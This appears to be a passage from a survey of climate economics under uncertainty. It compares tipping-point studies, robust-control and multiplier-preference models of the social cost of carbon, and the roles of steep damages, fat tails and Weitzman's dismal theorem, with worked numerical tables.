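| Risk aversion | Model coefficient | Attitude to ambiguity | Additional abatement | Carbon tax in 2015, $ per tonne of CO₂ | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
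| No catastrophe | | | 0% | 17.7 | 3.1 °C |
| 0 | 0 | neutral | 13.4% | 20.4 | 2.91 °C |
| 1 | 0 | likes it | 14.9% | 20.7 | 2.89 °C |
| 1 | 1 | neutral | 15.3% | 20.8 | 2.89 °C |
| 1 | 10 | averse | 18.8% | 21.5 | 2.84 °C |
| 10 | 0 | likes it | 30.9% | 24.1 | 2.67 °C |
| 10 | 1 | likes it | 32.2% | 24.4 | 2.65 °C |
| 10 | 10 | neutral | 42.4% | 27.0 | 2.50 °C |

The expected cost of the catastrophe alone adds 13.4%. Increasing the model coefficient from 0 to 10 raises the figure from 14.9% to 18.8% when risk aversion is 1, and from 30.9% to 42.4% when risk aversion is 10.

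The increase from 30.9% to 42.4% comes from removing a liking for ambiguity, not from adding an aversion to it. With risk aversion at 10, a planner whose model coefficient is 0 likes ambiguity, and one whose coefficient is 10 is neutral. With risk aversion at 1, the ambiguity-neutral value is 15.3%, and ambiguity aversion adds 3.5 percentage points. That lowers warming in 2100 by 0.05 °C and reduces the experts' average probability of collapse from 6.4% to 6.2%.

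Risk aversion has a much larger effect than ambiguity aversion. Berger and colleagues estimate that model uncertainty aversion has between a quarter and a half of the effect of risk aversion. To illustrate this, they raise each coefficient to 10 on its own, which gives additional abatement of 32.2% for risk aversion and 18.8% for model uncertainty aversion. But the planner in the 32.2% case likes ambiguity, which holds abatement down. When an expected-utility planner becomes more risk-averse, both coefficients rise together, and additional abatement increases from 15.3% to 42.4%. On that comparison, risk aversion adds 27 percentage points and ambiguity aversion adds 3.5.

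This is because most of the uncertainty would remain even if the planner knew which expert was right. If that expert gave a 10% chance of collapse, the planner still wouldn't know whether the collapse would happen. At the warming that the ambiguity-averse planner chooses, the experts' average probability is 6.2%, and the effective probability that Berger and colleagues report implies a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points between experts. By a rough calculation, this disagreement makes up only a sixth of the total variance in whether the collapse occurs. Ambiguity aversion adds caution only about that sixth, while higher risk aversion in an expected-utility planner adds caution about all of the variance.

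### Sensitivity to the loss and to other assumptions

The results are very sensitive to the size of the loss. Berger and colleagues repeated the calculation with risk aversion at 4, again raising the model coefficient from 0 to 10:

| Permanent loss of output | Fall in cumulative emissions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 8.1% |
| 30% | 19.8% |

The caption describes these figures as differences in percentage points, but the 8.1% is a proportional fall in emissions, from 3,045 to 2,799 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The same change raises additional abatement by 6.5 percentage points, from 20.1% to 26.6%. The comparison also starts from a planner who likes ambiguity, since a model coefficient of 0 is below the risk aversion of 4. Starting instead from an ambiguity-neutral planner, whose additional abatement is 23%, emissions fall by about 5%.

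Other assumptions change the result less. The fall in emissions is 10.3% if the planner discounts future utility at 0.1% a year and 3.3% at 3% a year. It is 2.4% if climate sensitivity is 1.5 °C and 9.6% if it is 4.5 °C. An earlier catastrophe also strengthens the effect. The fall in emissions up to 2075 is 8.5% if the planner learns the outcome in 2075 and 3.5% if the planner learns it in 2125.

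None of these changes reverses the sign, and Berger and colleagues report that the maxmin rule gives qualitatively similar results. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure within their model, but its size depends on an assumed loss that is hard to estimate. With the model coefficient at 10, raising that loss from 20% to 30% of output increases the carbon tax from $23.2 to $30.0. In the earlier comparison, moving from ambiguity neutrality to ambiguity aversion adds only $0.7.

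### Why the two teams reach different conclusions

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what the teams measure. Berger and colleagues emphasise cumulative abatement over ninety years, while Lemoine and Traeger emphasise today's tax. Ambiguity aversion raises Berger and colleagues' tax from $20.8 to $21.5, or about 3%. Lemoine and Traeger's largest increase is from $18 to $19. Both increases are small compared with the effect of including the catastrophe in the models.

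Lemoine and Traeger treat the whole chance of tipping as ambiguous, because nobody can derive the threshold's location from data. Berger and colleagues instead treat each expert's probability as an ordinary risk and count only the disagreement between experts as ambiguity.

In their table, raising both coefficients from 1 to 10 increases the tax by 30%, from $20.8 to $27.0. Because the collapse is the only uncertain event in their model, this change has the same effect as treating the entire chance of collapse as ambiguous and becoming more averse to it. Lemoine and Traeger's planner treats the chance of tipping in nearly the same way, with a coefficient of 9.5, yet their tax changes by less than a dollar.

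The models do differ, and the type of loss probably explains most of the difference. A collapse permanently removes 20% of output, and the planner can do nothing afterwards to reduce that loss. Crossing Lemoine and Traeger's threshold makes later emissions more harmful, which the planner can partly offset by emitting less.

*Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty* (Lemoine and Rudik 2017) distinguishes policies that fix all future emissions in advance from policies that respond to events and new information. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, policy is fully responsive. Berger and colleagues' planner can respond only after 2100, when the outcome is already settled. Berger and colleagues' assumption would be closer to the truth if an ocean circulation already bound to collapse showed no clear sign of it for decades, which might happen. Immediate detection is more plausible for a change that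 quickly affects temperature or greenhouse gas concentrations.

The length of the time step may help explain Jensen and Traeger's small premium, but it probably matters little for tipping points. A tipping point brings its whole loss into the planner's valuation in the year it happens, whereas disagreement about climate sensitivity emerges a little each year. As long as the annual chances of tipping are small, the penalties for separate years add up to about as much as a single penalty on their combined chance.

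The better classification depends on what an expert's probability means. Lemoine and Traeger reserve "objective risk" for probabilities that can be obtained from data, such as those for year-to-year variation in temperature. No such record exists for collapses of the Atlantic circulation under modern warming, so even one scientist's 10% is a judgement, and an ambiguity-averse planner could reasonably distrust it even if all the other scientists agreed. But a planner who distrusts every such probability is hard to tell apart from one who is more risk-averse about catastrophes, and the same model then gives an ambiguity premium of 3% or 30% depending on which uncertainty is classified as ambiguity.

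## Robust control and multiplier preferences

The studies described so far mostly give the planner a list of models and assume that one of them is right. From 2001 onwards, the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent dropped that assumption by adapting robust control, a set of engineering methods for steering a machine that doesn't behave quite as its equations predict. Their planner has one *baseline* model, regards it as a good approximation, and wants a policy that still works tolerably well if the model is wrong in a way nobody has specified.

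### The imagined opponent

To find such a policy, the planner imagines an opponent who distorts the baseline probabilities to do as much harm as possible. An opponent with a free hand would always make the worst outcome certain, so the planner imagines that distortions are costly. Let m be the factor by which the opponent multiplies the baseline probability of each outcome. The cost is a penalty parameter θ times the *relative entropy* of the distortion,

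E[m log m].

Relative entropy is zero if the opponent changes nothing, and it grows as the distorted probabilities become easier to tell apart from the baseline in data. For example, shifting the mean of a normal distribution by d standard deviations gives a relative entropy of d²/2.

The value of a policy *a* is what remains after the opponent has done the most worthwhile damage:

V(a) = min over m of { E[m u(a)] + θ E[m log m] },

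where m must average one so that the distorted probabilities still add up. At the minimum, u + θ(log m + 1) is the same for every outcome, so log m falls in step with u/θ. This gives

m* = e^(−u/θ) / E[e^(−u/θ)].

The opponent shifts probability towards bad outcomes, and the shift grows exponentially with how bad they are. Putting m* back into the formula gives

V(a) = −θ log E[e^(−u(a)/θ)].

Economists call this rule *multiplier preferences*. When θ is very large, the penalty on distortions is so high that the planner ignores them and maximises expected utility under the baseline. As θ falls towards zero, the planner considers only the worst outcome that the baseline allows.

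Take again the catastrophe that lowers consumption from 1 to 0.8, with logarithmic utility and a baseline probability of 10%.

| θ | Distorted probability of catastrophe | Consumption the planner would give up to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (expected utility) | 10% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 12% | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 5.9% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 18% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 20% |

The opponent can only rescale probabilities, and rescaling zero leaves zero. A planner whose baseline rules out losses above 20% therefore gets no protection against a loss of 50%, whatever the value of θ. In models with continuous random shocks, the opponent can shift the average shock but cannot make the shocks more volatile. (If very large losses are too likely under the baseline, the expectation in the formula becomes infinite, a problem for a later section.)

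### Ambiguity, misspecification and risk aversion

The same penalty can apply to the weights on a list of models instead of to the outcomes within one model. The value is then

V(a) = −θ log Σ p_m e^(−EU_m(a)/θ),

which ranks policies exactly as the smooth ambiguity model does with an exponential φ and a coefficient of 1/θ. Maxmin has the same structure with a cruder penalty: the opponent pays nothing for distributions inside the set C and can't use any others. A planner can also cap the relative entropy at some level instead of putting a price on it, which is maxmin over all distributions close enough to the baseline. The multiplier θ is then the price that corresponds to the cap.

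Under ambiguity, the opponent can distort only the weights on the models, whereas under *misspecification* it can also distort the probabilities inside each model. In the earlier example, where the two models gave a 1% and a 19% chance of catastrophe, reweighting with a coefficient of 10 produced an effective probability of only 11.8%. Distorting the probabilities inside each model, with θ = 0.1, raises the 19% to 69% and the 1% to 9%.

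The coefficient, 1/θ, is 10 in both calculations, but it has a much larger effect in the second because the planner distrusts the whole chance of catastrophe and not only the disagreement about it. The tipping-point studies also differed in which of these treatments they used.

Distrust of a single model can be impossible to tell apart from risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, e^(−u/θ) is consumption raised to the power −1/θ, so a planner with multiplier preferences ranks policies exactly as an expected-utility planner with relative risk aversion of 1 + 1/θ would. At θ = 0.1, that relative risk aversion is 11.

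### When fear of a wrong model increases pollution

The precautionary principle is often taken to mean that more uncertainty calls for more preventive action. In *Pollution control with uncertain stock dynamics*, Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas (2012) used robust control to find out when this is true.

In their model, emissions are useful but add to a stock of pollution P, which decays naturally and fluctuates at random. The opponent adds an amount v to the random shocks and pays θv²/2 for it. The most harmful choice is

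v = −(σ/θ) V′(P),

where σ is the size of the shocks and V′(P), a negative number, is the effect of one more unit of pollution on welfare. The opponent therefore pushes pollution up, and pushes hardest when another unit would do the most harm. If emissions are the government's only decision, a lower θ always leads it to emit less at any given level of pollution.

The result can change if the government can also pay once, at the start, to protect itself. Damage is zsP², where s is a constant, and the government can lower z from 1 towards 0 at a cost of z^(−k) − 1. Greater uncertainty always makes it spend more on this protection. But a well-protected government has less reason to limit emissions, so if protection is cheap enough, greater uncertainty can raise emissions.

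*When, and how, to be precautious* (Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas, 2011), a set of slides on an earlier version of the published article, gives numerical examples for three values of k, the cost of protection. When protection is expensive (k = 5), more uncertainty lowers emissions at every level of pollution. When k = 1.8, more uncertainty raises emissions once pollution is high enough, and when k = 1.5, it raises them at every level. In the published article, Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas calibrated the model to climate change and found such a reversal very unlikely. The examples still show that precaution need not mean abatement if the government has a cheaper way to reduce its exposure.

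### Half of the social cost of carbon

*Pricing Uncertainty Induced by Climate Change* (Barnett, Brock and Hansen, 2020) includes both ambiguity and misspecification in one climate-economy model. The modeled economy divides output among consumption, investment in capital and exploration for fossil fuels. Warming is proportional to cumulative emissions. The mean estimate across climate models is about 1.7 °C per trillion tonnes of carbon, with a 5–95% range of 0.9 to 2.5 °C.

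The planner also gives equal weight to two damage curves. In the first, 3 °C of warming reduces output by about 2%, close to Nordhaus's estimates. The second matches the first up to a threshold, then rises even more steeply than Weitzman's curve over part of the range.

The planner has one penalty parameter for reweighting the models, ξ_p, and another for distorting the random shocks within each model, ξ_m. Suppose that model m implies that the planner's expected future welfare changes at an average rate μ_m, and that σ_V measures how strongly random shocks affect it. The planner then acts as if the rate of change were

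−ξ_p log Σ p_m e^(−μ_m/ξ_p) − |σ_V|²/(2ξ_m).

The first term contains the adjustment for ambiguity, and the second contains the adjustment for misspecification. Barnett and colleagues set ξ_m to infinity in their calculations, which removes the second term, and left the size of the misspecification effect for later work. Their numbers therefore measure the effect of ambiguity about climate sensitivity and damages.

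Two other simplifications affect the result. Utility is logarithmic, which makes the model much easier to solve but fixes ordinary risk aversion at 1, so most of the planner's caution comes from ξ_p. The planner also never learns. Barnett and colleagues defend this by citing a 2007 article by Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker, who observed that three decades of research had barely narrowed the range of climate projections. The IPCC narrowed its range for climate sensitivity in 2021, a year after Barnett and colleagues' article came out.

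To separate the effect of ambiguity, they calculate the social cost of carbon twice along the same emissions path, once with the adjusted probabilities and once with the original ones. The difference is the uncertainty component, and it makes up roughly half of the total. (A further component, the private cost of using up fuel reserves, is negligible.)

The adjusted probabilities change surprisingly little compared with that result. The weight on the low damage curve stays at 50% for the first fifty years, because the two curves agree at low temperatures. It then falls to 46% after 75 years and 42% after a century.

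Small shifts can have a large effect here because climate sensitivity enters the cost of carbon twice. Both the warming that a tonne of carbon adds and the warming already present are proportional to the sensitivity. Where damages curve upwards, the future cost of a tonne therefore contains the square of the sensitivity multiplied by the curvature of the damage function, so the effects of putting extra weight on high sensitivities and on the steep damage curve multiply. The planner also discounts utility at only 1% a year, so the later decades, when the shifts are largest, count for a lot.

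Barnett and colleagues also consider warming that slows economic growth instead of reducing the level of output, using estimates by Burke, Davis and Diffenbaugh (2018). Emissions in the table are in billions of tonnes of carbon a year, and costs are in 2010 dollars per tonne of carbon.

| Year | Emissions, no ambiguity aversion | Social cost of carbon | Emissions, with ambiguity aversion | Social cost of carbon | Uncertainty component |
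|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | $240 | 1.4 | $411 | $209 |
| 50 | 2.0 | $708 | 1.2 | $1,168 | $590 |
| 100 | 1.8 | $1,996 | 1.1 | $3,244 | $1,638 |

Ambiguity aversion raises the initial carbon tax by 71%, from $240 to $411 per tonne of carbon (about $65 to $112 per tonne of carbon dioxide). The uncertainty component is again about half of the total, but the tax does not double, because the ambiguity-averse planner emits less and this lowers the cost under the original probabilities to $202. The 71% is the figure to compare with the premium of up to 8% that Jensen and Traeger found with DICE's damages.

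Barnett and colleagues are sceptical of their own growth results. The estimates rely on how hotter and poorer countries have responded to temperature, and those responses may overstate the harm to other economies.

### Carbon, temperature or damages?

In *Climate Change Uncertainty Spillover in the Macroeconomy*, Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2021) asked which uncertainties matter most. They combined nine models of how long carbon stays in the atmosphere with sixteen models of how the atmosphere warms in response, to get 144 equally weighted climate models. The planner also considers twenty damage curves, which diverge only beyond a temperature threshold.

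This planner learns the true damage curve all at once, at some point between 1.5 and 2 °C of warming. The annual chance of learning it rises from about 2% at 1.6 °C to about a third at 1.9 °C. The opponent can reweight the 144 climate models, change the odds on the damage curves, and change when the planner learns the true curve, so the calculation includes misspecification as well as ambiguity.

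With the middle of three penalties for model misspecification, the planner emits about 20% less than an expected-utility planner would at the same temperature, before learning anything about the damage curve. The social cost of carbon is 20–30% higher. The planner therefore cuts emissions without waiting for better information, and raises them later if the curve turns out to be one of the few mild ones.

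Barnett and colleagues compare the sources of uncertainty by keeping the emissions path fixed and letting the opponent distort one source at a time. When they isolate the carbon models, for instance, the opponent may reweight those nine models but cannot change the relative weights of the sixteen temperature models. Disagreement about temperature adds considerably more to the cost of emissions than disagreement about carbon, and both contributions stay roughly constant. Uncertainty about damages accounts for less than half of the total adjustment at first, but more than half by the time warming reaches 1.5 °C.

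These shares apply to the path of a cautious planner, who in this model takes fifty to seventy-five years to reach 1.5 °C. Barnett and colleagues point out that the shares could be very different under business as usual, where the world would reach the uncertain part of the damage curve much sooner.

In *Optimal Climate Policy When Damages Are Unknown* (Rudik, 2020), the planner gradually learns about damages by observing them. Rudik estimates that this learning is worth $750 billion in expected welfare. But a planner who learns only about the parameters of the wrong damage function may never discover the error. Rudik finds that robust control may be beneficial if the assumed function leaves out catastrophic damages. In the working paper, Rudik (2016) warned that the gains from learning and robust control could take decades or centuries to arrive.

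### Uncertainty about clean technology

In another example from the 2021 paper, two technological breakthroughs arrive at random, each after an expected wait of twenty years. The first halves both the cost of abatement and the emissions from each unit of output, and the second makes the economy carbon-neutral. The opponent now does the most harm by delaying the first breakthrough. The planner acts as if the probability of that breakthrough were about 25% lower than under the baseline at the middle penalty setting, and about 70% lower at the most cautious setting. The probabilities of the damage curves shift much less, because new technology would probably arrive in time to avoid the worst damage.

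In that example, breakthroughs arrive at a fixed rate, so the planner can't speed them up. In *How Should Climate Change Uncertainty Impact Social Valuation and Policy?*, Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2023) let the planner pay for research that makes a carbon-neutral economy more likely.

The newest results are in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, a set of slides by Barnett, Brock and colleagues (May 2026). In their model, a single breakthrough would end emissions at no further cost, and its chance of arriving in any year is proportional to a stock of knowledge that research builds up. The table shows research spending as a share of output when the opponent can distort different parts of the model. Each penalty is listed as the level of risk aversion that is mathematically equivalent to it when the opponent can distort everything.

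| What the opponent can distort | Equivalent to risk aversion of 11 | Equivalent to risk aversion of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Climate | 0.63% | 0.64% |
| Damages | 0.67% | 0.71% |
| Economic productivity | 0.61% | 0.58% |
| Technology | 1.23% | 2.23% |
| Everything | 1.44% | 3.34% |

Doubt about technology has by far the largest effect. The sources of doubt also reinforce one another. In the right-hand column, distorting everything at once adds 2.7 percentage points, while the separate changes add up to 1.6. Emissions respond much less than research does. Greater aversion lowers emissions modestly even before the damage curve becomes known.

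Pessimism about a breakthrough at first leads the planner to spend more on achieving it, which seems odd, but the effect eventually reverses. Barnett and colleagues report research spending for a wide range of penalties in a calculation where the planner doubts only the timing of the breakthrough. The second row gives this spending as a multiple of what a planner without such doubts would spend.

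| Equivalent risk aversion | 1 | 11 | 21 | 101 | 112 | 126 | 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

A stripped-down calculation reproduces this rise and fall. Suppose the planner discounts the future at δ = 1% a year, and existing knowledge gives a baseline chance of J = 5% a year that the breakthrough arrives. Let D be the gain in welfare when it arrives. The opponent multiplies the 5% by a factor g = e^(−D/ξ), and the value of a little more knowledge is proportional to

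ξ(1 − g) / (δ + Jg).

If the gain is 1 for a planner without doubts, the results are:

| ξ | Gain from the breakthrough | Annual chance the planner acts on | Relative value of more knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1.0 | 5% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.6% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.8% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.005% | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | almost zero | 0.6 |

A planner who expects a long wait for the breakthrough places a lower value on life without it, so the gain from achieving it grows. Knowledge also stays useful for longer, because it is useful only until the breakthrough arrives. But the opponent can always respond to extra research by suppressing the improved chance of a breakthrough, and the benefit from each unit of that chance can never exceed ξ, so research looks nearly futile when ξ is very small.

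Barnett and colleagues describe the research in their model as a "big project" like the Manhattan or Apollo programmes, where the uncertainty is about when the project will succeed. Their planner also receives the whole social benefit. Neither condition holds for a private investor choosing among uncertain technologies, and ambiguity may deter such an investor, as an earlier section explained.

### Extreme aversion or ambiguity?

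Jensen and Traeger attribute most large premiums to decision rules that amount to infinite ambiguity aversion, and the same explanation could apply here. If so, results such as those of Barnett and colleagues show what an extraordinarily cautious planner would do, but reveal little about how much ambiguity itself matters.

In smooth ambiguity models, a fixed coefficient of ambiguity aversion has less effect as time steps get shorter, and would have none in continuous time. The continuous-time version in the 2020 article avoids this because its formula with ξ_p implicitly divides 1/ξ_p by the length of the time step, so the coefficient grows without limit as the step shrinks.

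Converted roughly to annual steps, the ξ_p of 1/4,000 behind the main result corresponds to a coefficient of about 4,000. Jensen and Traeger stopped at 100 on the same scale. The value for growth damages, 1/175, corresponds to about 175, so the objection applies less strongly to the growth result, although that result depends on damage estimates that its own authors distrust.

A similar complaint about misspecification applies to the 2021 paper. Barnett and colleagues calculate that their mildest penalty setting is equivalent to a risk aversion of 21, which they call "certainly large", though not unusual in research on asset prices. The same formula gives about 101 for the middle setting, which produced the 20–30% increase in the social cost of carbon. Few economists would find it informative that an ordinary expected-utility planner with a risk aversion of 101 chose a high carbon tax.

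Barnett and colleagues judge their settings by the resulting probabilities, not by the size of the coefficient. They follow the statistician I. J. Good's 1952 advice to inspect the worst-case beliefs and, if they look absurd, penalize distortions more heavily. In the 2021 paper, the adjustment raises the mean of the distribution for climate sensitivity by 0.26 °C per trillion tonnes of carbon. The adjusted distribution still spreads its weight over many of the 144 models, whereas maxmin would have put all the weight on the model with the worst consequences.

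A huge coefficient can produce such mild distortions because it multiplies tiny differences. If two models' welfare forecasts differ after one year by the equivalent of 0.01% of consumption, a coefficient of 4,000 changes their relative weight by a factor of only e^0.4, or about 1.5. A coefficient of 100 would change it by 1%. Jensen and Traeger's small premium and the large one in the 2020 article may thus partly reflect how much caution each model's coefficient implies for one year of disagreement between forecasts.

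Barnett and colleagues can also reply that the equivalence with risk aversion holds only if the planner distrusts every part of the model to the same degree. In the 2021 paper they remove the planner's doubts about ordinary economic growth and keep the doubts about climate and damages. Even the mildest setting of the growth doubts would have shifted one of the shocks by 0.7 standard deviations. A planner may reasonably trust a long record of economic growth more than a damage curve that nobody has yet observed.

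This is a good reply to the charge that the method is maxmin in disguise, but a weaker defence of the size of the premium. A Bayesian who believed the adjusted probabilities would put the same price on the damage from a tonne of carbon, so the calculation in effect shows how much the price rises if climate sensitivity and damages are somewhat worse than the average model implies. Barnett and colleagues largely accept this reading. They describe the framework as a disciplined way to test how sensitive policy is to prior beliefs, and say they chose ξ_p for illustration. In his slides *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (2025), Hansen likewise asks how much weight policy should give to best guesses and how much to potentially bad outcomes.

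Inspecting the probabilities at a single date can also make the distortions look milder than they are. Neither the 2020 nor the 2021 planner learns about climate sensitivity, so the opponent can apply the same shift every year and temperature data will never correct it. A 0.26 °C shift in the mean is easier to defend as a belief held today than as one the planner will still act on after another century of measurements.

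## Steep damages, fat tails and the limits of the effect

Steep damages, fat tails and one-off catastrophes are three different properties of a model. Damages are *steep* if each further degree of warming does much more damage than the last. A probability distribution has a *fat tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. A *one-off catastrophe* is a single event that either happens or doesn't, and does a fixed amount of harm if it happens. A common summary of this literature, that ambiguity aversion matters only when catastrophic damages have fat tails, conflates these properties.

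Most of the evidence behind the summary concerns steep damages and one-off catastrophes. The large effect Millner and colleagues found came from a steep damage curve, without a fat tail. Berger and colleagues model a collapse with only two outcomes, so it has no tail, yet the effect still grew with the size of the loss. Jensen and Traeger use a normal distribution and Lemoine and Traeger use a uniform one, neither of which is fat-tailed.

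Steep damages, large losses and fat tails all make bad outcomes weigh more in expected welfare, which is probably why people confuse them. Steep damages and large losses widen the gap between the welfare predicted by optimistic and pessimistic models, which increases the effect of ambiguity aversion. A fat tail, by contrast, can make the expected loss infinite even without ambiguity aversion.

### How the size of the loss changes the effect

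The table uses the same two equally weighted models as before, which put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and 19%, with logarithmic utility and an exponential φ with a coefficient of 10. Only the share of consumption destroyed by the catastrophe changes. The last two columns show how much consumption each planner would give up to rule out the catastrophe.

| Consumption lost | Weight of pessimistic model | Effective probability | Expected-utility planner pays | Ambiguity-averse planner pays |
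|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.52 | 10.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 11.8% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 0.98 | 18.7% | 21% | 31% |
| 99% | 1.00 | 19.0% | 37% | 55% |

Ambiguity aversion makes almost no difference with a 5% loss but nearly doubles the effective probability with a 90% loss, although the planner's attitudes and the models' forecasts are the same. The size of the loss matters much more than the aversion. Raising the loss from 5% to 99% multiplies what the expected-utility planner would pay by about 70, while ambiguity aversion raises the payment by at most about half in any row.

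Let π_m be the probability of catastrophe in model *m*, w_m the planner's original weight on that model, and ℓ the utility lost in a catastrophe. The adjusted weights are

ŵ_m = w_m e^(αℓπ_m) / Σ w_n e^(αℓπ_n).

The loss and the coefficient appear only as the product αℓ, so doubling the utility loss has the same effect on the weights as doubling the aversion. As long as the adjustment is small, the effective probability is approximately

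π̄ + αℓ × Var(π),

where π̄ is the average probability and Var(π) is the model disagreement that Berger and colleagues define. A large loss therefore does little without disagreement. If the two models put the chance at 9% and 11%, even a 99% loss raises the effective probability only to 10.4%, the same as a 5% loss does when the models say 1% and 19%.

The approximation fails for large losses. For a 90% loss, it would add almost 19 percentage points to the average probability, but the pessimistic model's probability is only 9 points above that average. Once nearly all the weight is on that model, a larger loss can barely raise the probability further.

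### An upper bound on the premium

This ceiling gives a simple bound on how much ambiguity aversion can add to the value of prevention. Suppose that a policy cuts the probability of catastrophe by the same small fraction in every model, and that the planner pays a known cost for it today. The benefit under model *m* is then proportional to π_m ℓ. An expected-utility planner averages these benefits with the original weights and an ambiguity-averse planner with the adjusted ones. With an exponential φ, the ratio of the two is

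Σ ŵ_m π_m / Σ w_m π_m ≤ π_max / π̄,

because no weighted average can exceed the highest probability, π_max. In the example, the bound is 19/10 = 1.9. No coefficient and no size of loss can raise the benefit by more than 90%.

The bound is tight only when the worst model is not much worse than the average. Suppose instead that the planner gives 99% of the weight to a model with a 1% chance of catastrophe and 1% to a model with a 50% chance. The average is 1.49%, so the bound is about 34. With a coefficient of 10, a 20% loss raises the effective probability to 2.4%, and a 90% loss raises it to 49.9%. The outlying model therefore matters little when the loss is moderate but determines the policy when the loss is enormous, in which case the planner's reasons for including it deserve more scrutiny than the coefficient.

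The bound is different for a policy that doesn't cut every probability by the same fraction. Ambiguity aversion can multiply the value of such a policy by at most the largest benefit in any model divided by the average benefit. If the policy works only in the pessimistic model of the original example, the limit is 2. If it works only in the optimistic model, ambiguity aversion lowers its value, and extreme aversion lowers it to zero.

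Under other forms of φ, ambiguity prudence multiplies the benefit by a further factor. If ambiguity aversion increases as prospects improve, this factor is below one, so the bound still holds. For example, with relative risk aversion of 2, a 99% loss and φ(x) = −(−x)¹¹, ambiguity aversion multiplies the benefit by 1.78 instead of 1.9.

If ambiguity aversion declines as prospects improve, the factor is above one and the bound can fail. Suppose utility is the square root of consumption, a catastrophe destroys everything, and φ is the logarithm. With probabilities of 1% and 19%, prudence adds only 0.5%. But if the probability in the pessimistic model rises from 19% to 99.99%, ambiguity aversion multiplies the benefit of a small proportional cut by almost 100, though the worst probability is only twice the average. This result combines two assumptions that are unusual together: that total loss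 is nearly certain in one model, and that aversion grows without limit as expected utility approaches zero.

### Thin and fat tails under two damage curves

The two-model example leaves out fat tails because its catastrophe has a fixed size. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compares a fat-tailed Pareto distribution for climate sensitivity with a thin-tailed normal one. Both give a 50% chance that sensitivity is above 3 °C and a 15% chance that it is above 4.5 °C.

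| Chance that climate sensitivity is above | 6 °C | 8 °C | 10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2% | 0.03% | 0.00007% |
| Pareto | 6% | 2.7% | 1.4% |

(Weitzman prints 0.3% for the normal distribution at 8 °C, but the stated calibration gives 0.03%.)

The fat tail alone has little effect under DICE's damages, as Weitzman acknowledges. In the version he used, 10 °C of warming reduces output by 19%. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year for two centuries, that loss leaves the world 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, which is equivalent to growing at 1.9% a year.

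A short calculation separates the effect of the tail from that of the damage curve. Under either curve, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + D) of its level without warming, where D grows as T² in DICE and, at high temperatures, as T^6.75 in Weitzman's steep version. With relative risk aversion of 2, the utility loss equals D, so the expected loss depends on the average of T² or T^6.75. The table covers only the half of cases in which climate sensitivity is above 3 °C. Assuming no ambiguity aversion, it shows the certain loss of consumption that would be as bad as the uncertain warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

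| | Normal distribution | Pareto distribution |
|---|---|---|
| DICE damages | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| Steep damages | 19% | 100% |

Steep damages alone quadruple the loss and a fat tail alone raises it by half, but with both the loss is total. In Weitzman's Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding T falls roughly as 1/T³, so the average of T² is finite but the average of T^6.75 is infinite.

The bottom-right figure comes from temperatures too high to be taken seriously as forecasts, and it depends largely on where the analyst cuts off the temperature distribution. If the analyst discards everything above 20 °C and scales up the remaining probabilities, the loss is 90%. With a cut-off at 10 °C, it is 41%.

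Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, gives a general condition that keeps the ingredients apart. Suppose that the probability density of warming falls as T^−g at high temperatures, damages divide consumption by something that grows as T^γ, and relative risk aversion is η, with η above 1. Expected utility is then finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

The parameter g describes how fat the tail is, γ how steeply damages rise, and η how much worse each loss feels than the last. Even with DICE's damages, a fat enough tail can keep expected utility from being finite. Roe and Baker's theoretical distribution for climate sensitivity has a g of 2. Expected utility is then finite only if η is below 1.5 with DICE's γ of 2, or below 1.15 with a γ of 6.7. Economists often use an η of 2, which is above both limits.

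### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The fat tail in that calculation was an assumption. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that limited evidence produces one almost automatically, a result he called the *dismal theorem*.

His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption today is 1, future consumption is C, and Y = ln C is its growth. With discount factor β, the amount of consumption that people would give up today for one extra guaranteed unit in the future is

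β E[C^−η] = β E[e^(−ηY)].

If Y is normal with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, this price is β e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite. But suppose people don't know s, which Weitzman interprets as something like climate sensitivity, and have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. They start from a prior proportional to s^−k, which favours no particular scale of measurement. When they average over the possible values of s, their forecast for Y follows Student's t-distribution instead of a normal one, and its tails fall only as a power of Y.

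The price then becomes infinite. For worse and worse growth rates, the probability falls as a power law while the marginal utility of consumption rises exponentially, so their product grows without limit. More observations make the tail thinner, but it still follows a power law after any finite number of them.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman puts a floor under consumption, below which society dies. He derives the floor from a parameter λ, modelled on the value of a statistical life. λ measures how much extra consumption people would require to accept a small chance of that outcome. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ). A λ of 100 times annual consumption, roughly what studies of individual lives suggest, puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption. A λ of 1,000, which might better represent a civilisation, puts it at 0.1%. By the theorem, the price grows without limit as λ does, for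 any given amount of evidence.

It therefore has to assume that relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption approaches zero, that evidence about s is finite, that the prior leaves enough probability on very large values of s, and that losses have no known limit. The last assumption matters most in practice. For any fixed λ, enough evidence brings the price back to its correct value, but no single amount of evidence is enough for every λ.

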